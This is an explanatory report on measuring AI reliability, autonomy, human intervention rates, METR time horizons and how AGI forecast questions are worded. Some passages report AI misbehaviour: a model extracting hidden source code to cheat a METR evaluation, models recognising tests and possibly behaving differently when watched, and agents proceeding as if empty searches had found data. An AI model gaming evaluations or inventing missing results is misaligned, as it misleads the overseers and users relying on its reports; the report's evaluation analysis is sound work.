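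The scores overstate everyday failure rates because Kelly and colleagues selected questions and variants that at least one model had failed. Suppose one in twenty ordinary easy questions is like those in the exam, and a model never fails the others. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% failure rate on single tries would then be about 0.1% in everyday use. The exam is better evidence of where models fail and which are most consistent, partly because the questions weren't written to catch most of the models tested. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the question writing had finished. Kelly and colleagues did later use the tested models' answers to help check the questions for faults and choose which variants to drop.

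### How consistent people would be

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure human consistency, so the exam doesn't show that AI is less dependable than people at easy things. Each person answered only the original questions, and answered each one once. On the originals in the final exam, 90.8% of people's answers were right, and a reviewer attributed every mistake to the person rather than the question.

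Those figures put rough limits on what people would score, if the variants are as hard for them as the originals. Nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get any one of them right, so the average person would score at most 91%. If every mistake were independent, they would score 21%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is slightly above the upper limit, though the difference is within the margin of error. The 91% is probably a little too high, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped the questions that fewer than three of four people solved. A careful person with a reason to double-check might do much better.

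Human consistency is difficult to measure directly because people remember their answers, but researchers have measured it in grading by having graders mark the same work again. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) summarizes a study by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people graded programming work with the same marking guide. The graders hardly agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked work. A definition that requires AI to give the same grade every time would set a standard that these people could not meet.

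For a fair comparison, testers could give people reworded versions of the same tasks several weeks apart, and give both people and AI credit for a task only if they succeed on every attempt.

### Jaggedness and how to test for it

A system is jagged if it does very well in general but fails on particular inputs, often ones that look no harder than the rest. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Generalizing from a benchmark is risky when a system is jagged, because a model that passes one version of a task may fail another. Testers can look for jaggedness by changing a task in ways that would not trouble a competent person.

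| Change | Example | What a robust system does |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded task | "End my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" | Gets the same result |
| Irrelevant detail | A request for a sales report mentions that the office is moving | Ignores it |
| Missing file | The March figures are not in the folder | Reports the gap and doesn't invent figures |
| Unfamiliar format | The columns are in a new order, with the day before the month | Gets the same result |
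| Altered detail that matters | A famous riddle with one condition changed | Answers the new riddle |

Models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, or accept a false premise. These errors made up 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. People make them too. When four people were asked about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

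In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues made several of these changes systematically. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and customer service. They wrote five paraphrases of each task, renamed and reformatted the data, and made tools fail 20% of the time. Most models handled the new formats and tool failures well but were still sensitive to rewording, though the newest were somewhat less so. Over that period, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

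Wording and formatting also affect results outside customer service. *FormInv* (2026) reworded mathematical statements without changing their meaning. All nine models it covered were inconsistent, more so on hard theorems than on easier ones. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues showing that even formatting and hardware choice can change conclusions about how well models reason in mathematics.

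The good result for broken tools is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues, who traced 97% of Astra's failures to problems with tools. But their category also includes searches that find nothing, after which some agents carried on as if they had found what they needed. Retrying fixes a connection that timed out, but it won't produce a record that doesn't exist. A test of missing files therefore needs its own scoring rule, under which an agent fails if it invents the contents and succeeds if it reports that the file is missing.

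To measure how irrelevant details affect performance, testers need to run the same tasks with and without them. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files to its office tasks, but the best model's 30% pass rate doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from those files.

Rabanser and colleagues score robustness as accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. A system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio can hide uneven effects, because a system that newly fails ten tasks and newly passes ten others still scores 1. Comparing the results task by task would show all twenty changes.

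Models can also often recognize a test, as Gemini 3 did when it worked out the color code of the ARC puzzles from the numbers alone. A model that recognizes a test may take more care than it would at work, or otherwise behave differently, so passing doesn't guarantee the same behavior in use. Testers can make test tasks look like ordinary requests and have experts check a random sample of the system's past work for customers. If the error rate in that sample is much higher than in the test, the test result should count for little.

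### Choosing a requirement from the cost of an error

How reliable a system has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. If nobody checks the work, using AI instead of a person makes financial sense as long as its error rate is below this limit:

> highest acceptable error rate = person's error rate + (saving per task ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose a person makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, and the AI saves $20 per task. The costs below are invented. The last column shows how many different tasks in a row a system would have to get right for testers to be 95% confident that its error rate is below the limit.

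| Error | Cost | Highest acceptable error rate | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wording in a memo | $100 | 21% | 13 |
| Wrong total in a sales report | $1,000 | 3% | 99 |
| Payment to the wrong account | $100,000 | 1.02% | 293 |

As errors get more expensive, the money saved by using the system instead of a person matters less, and the highest acceptable error rate approaches the person's own. A definition of AGI covers tasks with both cheap and expensive errors, so a sensible general requirement is that the system make mistakes no more often than the people it is compared with. Researchers measure time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, which are useful for comparing models but far too low for paying invoices.

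The limit also depends on whether someone checks the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works on its own. Someone may need only a few minutes to notice and correct an assistant's mistake.

Very harmful errors need a separate limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and an average can hide those few. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. A definition could, for example, require that a system fail the whole test if it deletes a customer database, however good its other results are.

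Testing alone can't establish that catastrophic errors are rare enough. If people cause a certain kind of disaster once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million tasks in a row without one to show that a system does no worse. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no benchmark could verify. It is more practical to require a person's approval for actions that could cause such errors. A claim that the system works autonomously should then list those actions.

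## Measuring autonomy: how often people step in

A system that needs approval before it deletes a database is less autonomous than one that doesn't, but it may be just as capable. People use "autonomous" to mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to handle employees' expense claims. The system may be *able* to finish the work alone, which a test could show if, say, it processed a hundred claims without help and got 98 right. Whether the company *allows* it to act alone depends on the settings, which might let it pay claims of up to $500 but require a manager's approval for larger ones. Whether people *leave* it alone in practice can be learned only from a record of what the manager did, because the manager might recheck every small claim out of habit or approve the large ones without reading them.

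Researchers' definitions differ in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* describes autonomy as the ability to operate without outside guidance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", which concerns permission rather than ability. The phrase "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's Charter could have either meaning.

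In a definition of AGI, autonomy should usually mean the ability to work without people stepping in, since permission to do so depends on how cautious the owner is. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI put autonomy on a separate scale for that reason. A forecast about jobs depends more on whether people leave the system alone, because a company saves little if its staff still check all the system's work.

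### Five levels, from operator to observer

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user, the person (or other AI) who asked for the work. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request. |
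| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent agree on a plan and divide the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take an important step. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

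Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of greater ability, because the model and its tools are the same at every level. A very capable agent is at Level 1 if it has to wait for instructions, while an agent that can only do sums can run unsupervised in the background.

So a developer can raise an agent's autonomy level just by removing the buttons that let a user step in. The agent might then write worse reports, because small errors build up over many steps when nobody corrects them. A product's level is useful to customers, but it isn't evidence of ability.

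Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a required success rate, it counts as Level 5. If it doesn't, it repeats the tasks with a person who can approve or reject its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it reaches the required rate. This can take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level where the agent seems likely to succeed.

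The result depends on the agent's ability. An agent might get half of a set of easy tasks right without help, but need a collaborator to get 95% of them right or to do harder ones. A claim that an agent "passed at Level 5" should therefore include the tasks and the required success rate.

### What counts as an intervention

Five levels are too few to distinguish an agent that needs one correction a week from one that needs ten a day. The intervention rate, per task or per hour, can do this, but the tester first has to decide what to count. Someone supervising an AI system that is writing a sales report might step in like this:

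| Intervention | Example | What the person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | "Yes, send it to the client." | Permission |
| Hint | "Have you thought about returned goods?" | A clue |
| Correction | "You counted the March sales twice." | The discovery of an error |
| Takeover | The person rewrites the conclusions | Part of the work |

A report should count each kind of intervention separately, because a takeover shows much more clearly than an approval does that the system can't do the job alone. An approval may add nothing to the work. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", in which users stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent suggests. But if the user rejects one request in ten for a good reason, each rejection is a correction. It makes sense to count only the questions that a competent person wouldn't need to ask. Asking which client should get a report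 wouldn't count, because a human employee would have to ask too.

The unit also matters. Suppose an AI system takes one hour to do a job that would take a person eight, and someone corrects it twice. That is two corrections per task, two per hour of running time, or one for every four hours of human work that the system replaces. If the developer made the system run at half speed, the rate per hour of running time would fall by half, although the system would still need two corrections to do the job. Dividing by hours of human work avoids this problem, and is fairer than a rate per task when some tasks take ten minutes and others take a week.

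People can also help before and after the period when interventions are counted. An engineer who spends two hours writing instructions that anticipate every likely mistake may not have to step in later. If nobody checks the finished work, nobody corrects it, and the intervention rate looks good even if the work contains errors. A claim should therefore state who prepared the task, how long that took, who checked the result and how many errors remained.

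### Two systems that both complete 80% of tasks

In an invented comparison of two systems, each task would take a person two hours. System A needs one correction in every 20 tasks, while System B needs three per task. Each correction takes ten minutes, and a person has to redo the 20% of tasks that fail.

| Minutes of a person's time, per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 10 | 10 |
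| Corrections | 0.5 | 30 |
| Final check | 10 | 10 |
| Redoing failed tasks | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 44.5 | 74 |

A saves about 75 of the original 120 minutes and B saves 46, although a leaderboard that lists only completed tasks would show them as equal. The figure for B assumes that someone knows when to step in. If a person has to watch B for the whole hour it spends on each task, the total human time rises to 104 minutes and B saves 16.

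Without its helper, B might complete 60% of the tasks or none of them, and only testing it alone would show which. For a definition of AGI, the success rate without help matters more.

A definition that allows some help could set a limit, such as one correction or takeover per 40 hours of human work. The right limit depends on how often people doing the same job need correcting, since managers also send back drafts written by people. Testers could count the interventions each professional in a group needs and set the AI's limit at the median.

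### What happens at work and on the road

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates that OpenAI published in November. The company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). An average therefore hides large differences between kinds of task, even within one company.

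The 46% isn't an intervention rate, because some of the other tasks may have needed a single hint and others a complete rewrite. The number of interventions would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once and may step in less often simply because they have less time to look at each one. Users can also be confused about their role. *Defining AI Agents* cites a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over, and others hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

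Driverless car companies have been counting interventions for longer. In the 2010s, California began requiring companies that tested self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but the rankings were unreliable because each company chose its own roads and judged for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. A company could improve its number by moving its tests from downtown San Francisco to a quiet suburb. An AI company can similarly improve its number by giving its agents easier tasks.

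When there is no driver in the car, staff in an office help it remotely. They often just answer a question, such as whether to go around a stopped truck, and a count of takeovers doesn't include these answers. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time, and confirmed that the cars needed this help every four to five miles. The same amount of help can therefore seem rare when reported as a share of time but constant when reported by distance.

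### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI works alone doesn't count interventions. It is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025 in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system would be expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

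1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a result that a computer can check.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
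3. The AI attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

The curve is a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones:

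> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This table shows two invented systems that both have a 50% horizon of eight hours:

| Length of task for a person | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
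| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% horizon is two hours for one system and only 30 minutes for the other, so a report should give both horizons.

An eight-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work without supervision. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Some eight-hour tasks are also consistently harder for a model than others, so it doesn't have an even chance of success on every one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

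### The latest estimates

These are some of METR's estimates from early 2026. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
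| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March, between the January estimates and Cotra's, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people much longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal cites a report by The Information and writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

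"About a work week" is too vague for a definition or a forecast. Either would need METR's own estimate, its interval and the success rate. If the interval were proportionally as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, a 40-hour estimate would have an interval of about 18 to 220 hours. The longer tasks should help narrow the interval.

### Why the estimates are uncertain

The January estimates used 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. This is a big problem for measuring the best models, because the task length at which they succeed half the time is estimated mostly from the longest tasks.

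The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 to 3.6 hours, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of the difference to the new tasks and to chance.

Human times are uncertain as well. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data is therefore better evidence of how fast AI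 is improving than of exactly how long a task it can do.

Even accurate time horizons can mislead someone comparing two models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

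When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A definition that uses time horizons therefore needs a rule for scoring cheating, and the simplest is to count it as failure.

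### A long time horizon can come with many interventions

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while ordinary work often depends on earlier conversations and on knowing what a colleague wants. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when work is graded on overall quality rather than by automatic checks alone.

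The November update included tasks that require more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Similarly, when Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own employees' work, none met its employee standard.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with results from real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the leading model on September 1, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

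This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from Epoch's capabilities index, not measured by METR. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks can sharply lower an 80% horizon, because no system can reach 80% on the short tasks if more than a fifth of them can't be done. But even if the true gap were only threefold, an employer who relied on the METR figure would have to help far more often than expected.

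A system with a long horizon can still fail often, even on METR's own kind of task. Suppose a manager gives each of the two invented systems with eight-hour horizons a week's work, 40 hours for a person. If the work consists of twenty two-hour tasks, the system with β = 1 fails about four of them and the other fails about seven. If it consists of eighty half-hour tasks, they fail about five and sixteen respectively. So a system with an eight-hour horizon can fail about four to sixteen times a week, before counting any hints or approvals.

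A spam filter, by contrast, has a very short time horizon because its task takes a person a few seconds, but it can sort mail for months with hardly anyone stepping in.

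## Turning the definition into a forecast question

A definition becomes a forecast question once it has a deadline and someone to decide the answer. Most published forecasts of AGI come from questions that don't specify the tools, error rate or amount of human help allowed, so forecasters make different assumptions about them. The dates they give depend partly on how the question is worded.

### Two questions that should have had similar answers

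The clearest example is a 2023 survey whose two forecasts of full automation were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports this survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

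| Chance of arrival | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The date when machines can do every occupation should be no later than the date when they can do every task, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation. This holds even if a job is more than a list of tasks, since coordinating them is also a task. Yet the gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys in this series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey gave an even chance of full automation within 122 years.

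Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who had just thought about surgeons may have found full automation harder to believe. They may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or pictured actual layoffs despite the instructions.

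The form of the answer also affected the forecast. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a certain number of years, and the rest gave the number of years until it reached a certain probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The widely cited date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of about 2057 and 2040.

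These dates are obsolete as predictions. The same researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved one in less than three years.

### Newer surveys

The newest large survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers answers from April and May 2026 and has a much more careful definition. A commercially available system counts as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as human labor. The definition doesn't mention tools or how often a person may step in.

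The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is earlier than the date by which AGI is as likely as not. For a forecaster who held all the experts' median views, the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

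The experts were also predicting a vote, because AGI would count as having arrived once more than half the panel agreed it had. Asking experts to predict a vote had already caused confusion about an earlier result from the same panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had reported 23% as if it were the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. After criticism, it reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A person could expect 23% of colleagues to choose it and still be nearly certain that those colleagues would be wrong.

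A summary can change even a careful definition. A footnote to the institute's announcement describes the same AGI question as when AI will outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is stricter than the 90th percentile, and a journalist who read only the footnote would report the wrong forecast.

The experts' dates may be too late. They predicted that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Underestimating a few months of progress suggests that the experts were not up to date on AI progress, though it doesn't prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong.

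The choice of forecasters can affect a forecast as much as the wording of the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, roughly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Many had probably joined the field because they expected AI to advance quickly.

### The two Metaculus questions

Articles about AI often cite two questions about AGI from the forecasting website Metaculus. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) followed seven months later and is harder. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

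| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| A text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a chatbot contest that no longer runs | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| The Winograd Schema Challenge, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to | At least 75% in every subject of a large question-and-answer test, and 90% on average |
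| A math score on the SAT, the US college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile of students | 90% on interview-level programming problems, on the first try |
| Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using robotic equipment |

The system also has to be "unified", which is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, one for each test. In the wording that Our World in Data (2023) quotes, it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the video game. But a forum critique, *None of these indicators actually imply…*, points out that someone could train an existing language model further on just the listed tests. The result would count as unified because a single network could do all the tests and talk about them,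 though it might have become worse at everything else. A definition can prevent this by keeping some of the tests secret until the system is finished.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports Mollick's view that by February 2026 AI had met three of the easier question's four conditions, leaving only the Atari game. The rules require one system to meet all four, but his evidence came from three different models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronouns and GPT-4 for the SAT. Newer models could very likely do all three. The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which nobody outside an AI company can check.

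The forecasts have moved in very different ways:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| After November 10, 2026 | | April 15, 2030 |

The first two rows come from Anthony's page and from a later list of Metaculus questions, and the last from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which was still open. In about a year, the forecast for general AI moved three years closer, while the one for weakly general AI hardly moved between the first two dates. The easier question probably now depends mostly on whether anyone will bother to test a modern model on a 1980s video game under the right conditions, and very little on AI's abilities, since AI is unlikely to have become so much better at the harder tests without getting any closer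 to passing the easier ones.

Under the harder question, a system that could do every office job in the world would fail if it couldn't assemble the model car. A score of 74% in one subject is also enough to fail, so a system that always gave the right answer could fail if a quarter or more of the reference answers in any subject were wrong. Most commercial models refuse certain requests, so a judge in the Turing test might identify one by asking for something its developer forbids.

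Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes a copy of the rules, which give three ways to settle the question: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developer that its system could pass, or a majority vote by Barnett and two experts of his choice. Whichever comes first decides the question. Accepting a developer's statement makes an answer more likely, since few companies will hire people to watch a robot build a toy car. It also means that a company could settle the question with a statement about its own product, if Metaculus found the statement credible.

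### Milestones for AI research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, mostly uses narrower milestones. The main one in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on two later milestones.

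A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

*Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group gives it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Elsewhere in the article, Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The two descriptions are close, but an AI might meet only the second if it could replace every office worker, most of whom are not top experts, and was still worse than the best lawyers and designers.

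Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. From this, they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Before METR's report, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then extended the trend in several ways and got dates for the AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speedup were only 1.3 times. AI's part would then be about 1.2 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

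These forecasts are far earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and this time the difference in wording can't explain the gap. They are for matching top experts at virtually everything, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile at 90% of office tasks and so should happen later. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and one had six more months of evidence.

Forecasters have good reasons to prefer a milestone like the AI researcher to AGI. It covers one occupation at a few companies, so nobody has to decide how to weigh nursing against accounting or whether the system must do physical work. If AI can do AI research better than people, later progress could be much faster, so the date of this milestone helps predict the dates of later ones. Some of the relevant quantities can already be measured, such as how much faster engineers say they work with AI and what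 share of a company's research tasks AI can do.

The disadvantage is that the milestone depends on a choice no company will have to make. A company whose AIs are excellent researchers can keep its best human researchers too, so outsiders would never see which it preferred. A measurable substitute is also hard to choose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had been using METR's time horizons to predict the Automated Coder, but they admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to it, or whether any would. Forecasters could instead ask whether an AI company will report, with an outside auditor's agreement, that AI completes 90% of its research tasks without help. This is less interesting than the original milestone, but people could agree on whether it had happened.

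### How to write a question with a clear answer

Someone writing a question has six decisions to make.

1. **Threshold.** The question needs a number, a comparison group and a rule for combining results. The number should also leave real doubt about the answer. AI already passes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, for instance, so almost everyone would give the same answer to a question about 45%.

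2. **System.** The rules should state whether one system has to do everything, whether the public must be able to use it, and what tools and budget it gets. A lab may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would ignore it.

3. **Evidence.** Somebody has to run the test and publish the result. If nobody has a reason to do so, as with the Atari game, the question can stay open for years after AI is good enough.

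4. **Judge.** A named person or panel should decide whether the evidence meets the rules. They shouldn't also decide what AGI really means, or forecasters will have to predict the judges' philosophy.

5. **Deadline.** A system may finish a test in December, appear in a paper in February and go on sale in May. The rules should say which date counts. Barnett's question uses the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, so the answer could turn out to be a date well in the past.

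6. **Retirement of the test.** Organizers may withdraw a test because it is full of mistakes, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. The rules can name a replacement or cancel the question. They shouldn't let it default to "no", since a broken test is no evidence that AI has failed.

Take the question "Will AGI arrive before 2028?" Suppose the person asking it mainly wants to know whether AI could take over freelance work on a computer. It could become:

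> Will an AI system on sale to the public reach an automation rate of at least 75% on the Remote Labor Index before January 1, 2028? One system must attempt all 240 projects, with the same tools and settings and no human help after the client's brief. It may spend up to $450 per project on average, at retail prices. Only verdicts from the index's human evaluators count. The system must finish its work before the deadline, and the organizers must publish the result by April 1, 2028. Three people with no financial interest in an AI company will decide by majority whether the published evidence meets these rules. If the organizers withdraw the index or replace more than 24 projects before any system qualifies, the question is canceled.

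The spending limit is based on the freelancers' average charge of about $600. At $450 per attempt and a 75% automation rate, each accepted project would cost $600, not counting the time people spend checking it. Human evaluators are necessary because the automated judge was too lenient. The 75% threshold is more of a guess, but 100% would be too high because even a second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project.

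The new question rightly no longer contains the word "AGI". The index leaves out physical work and conversations with clients, so a system could score 75% without being general. Many people will read only a question's title, and they are unlikely to guess from "weakly general AI" that the answer may depend on an Atari game. Someone who wants to forecast AGI will need several such questions, including ones about memory, reliability and learning. Separate questions make each answer clearer, but they don't settle how many answers must be "yes" for a system to count as AGI.

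### The case against any single threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that searching for a threshold is a mistake because no level of capability will suddenly transform the world. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because anyone could see that something had changed. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses would still have to redesign products, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes, which could take decades. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by a system's properties, and the effects depend on much more than those properties. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could recognize AGI only in retrospect, if at all.

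The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on the opposite view, that one level of capability matters more than the rest. This would be true if AI that is good enough at research starts improving itself quickly, whether or not hospitals and law firms have adopted it. METR's estimate is some evidence that this self-improvement has begun. But a twofold speedup is compatible with gradual change, and it is weak evidence of how quickly the rest of the economy will use the results.

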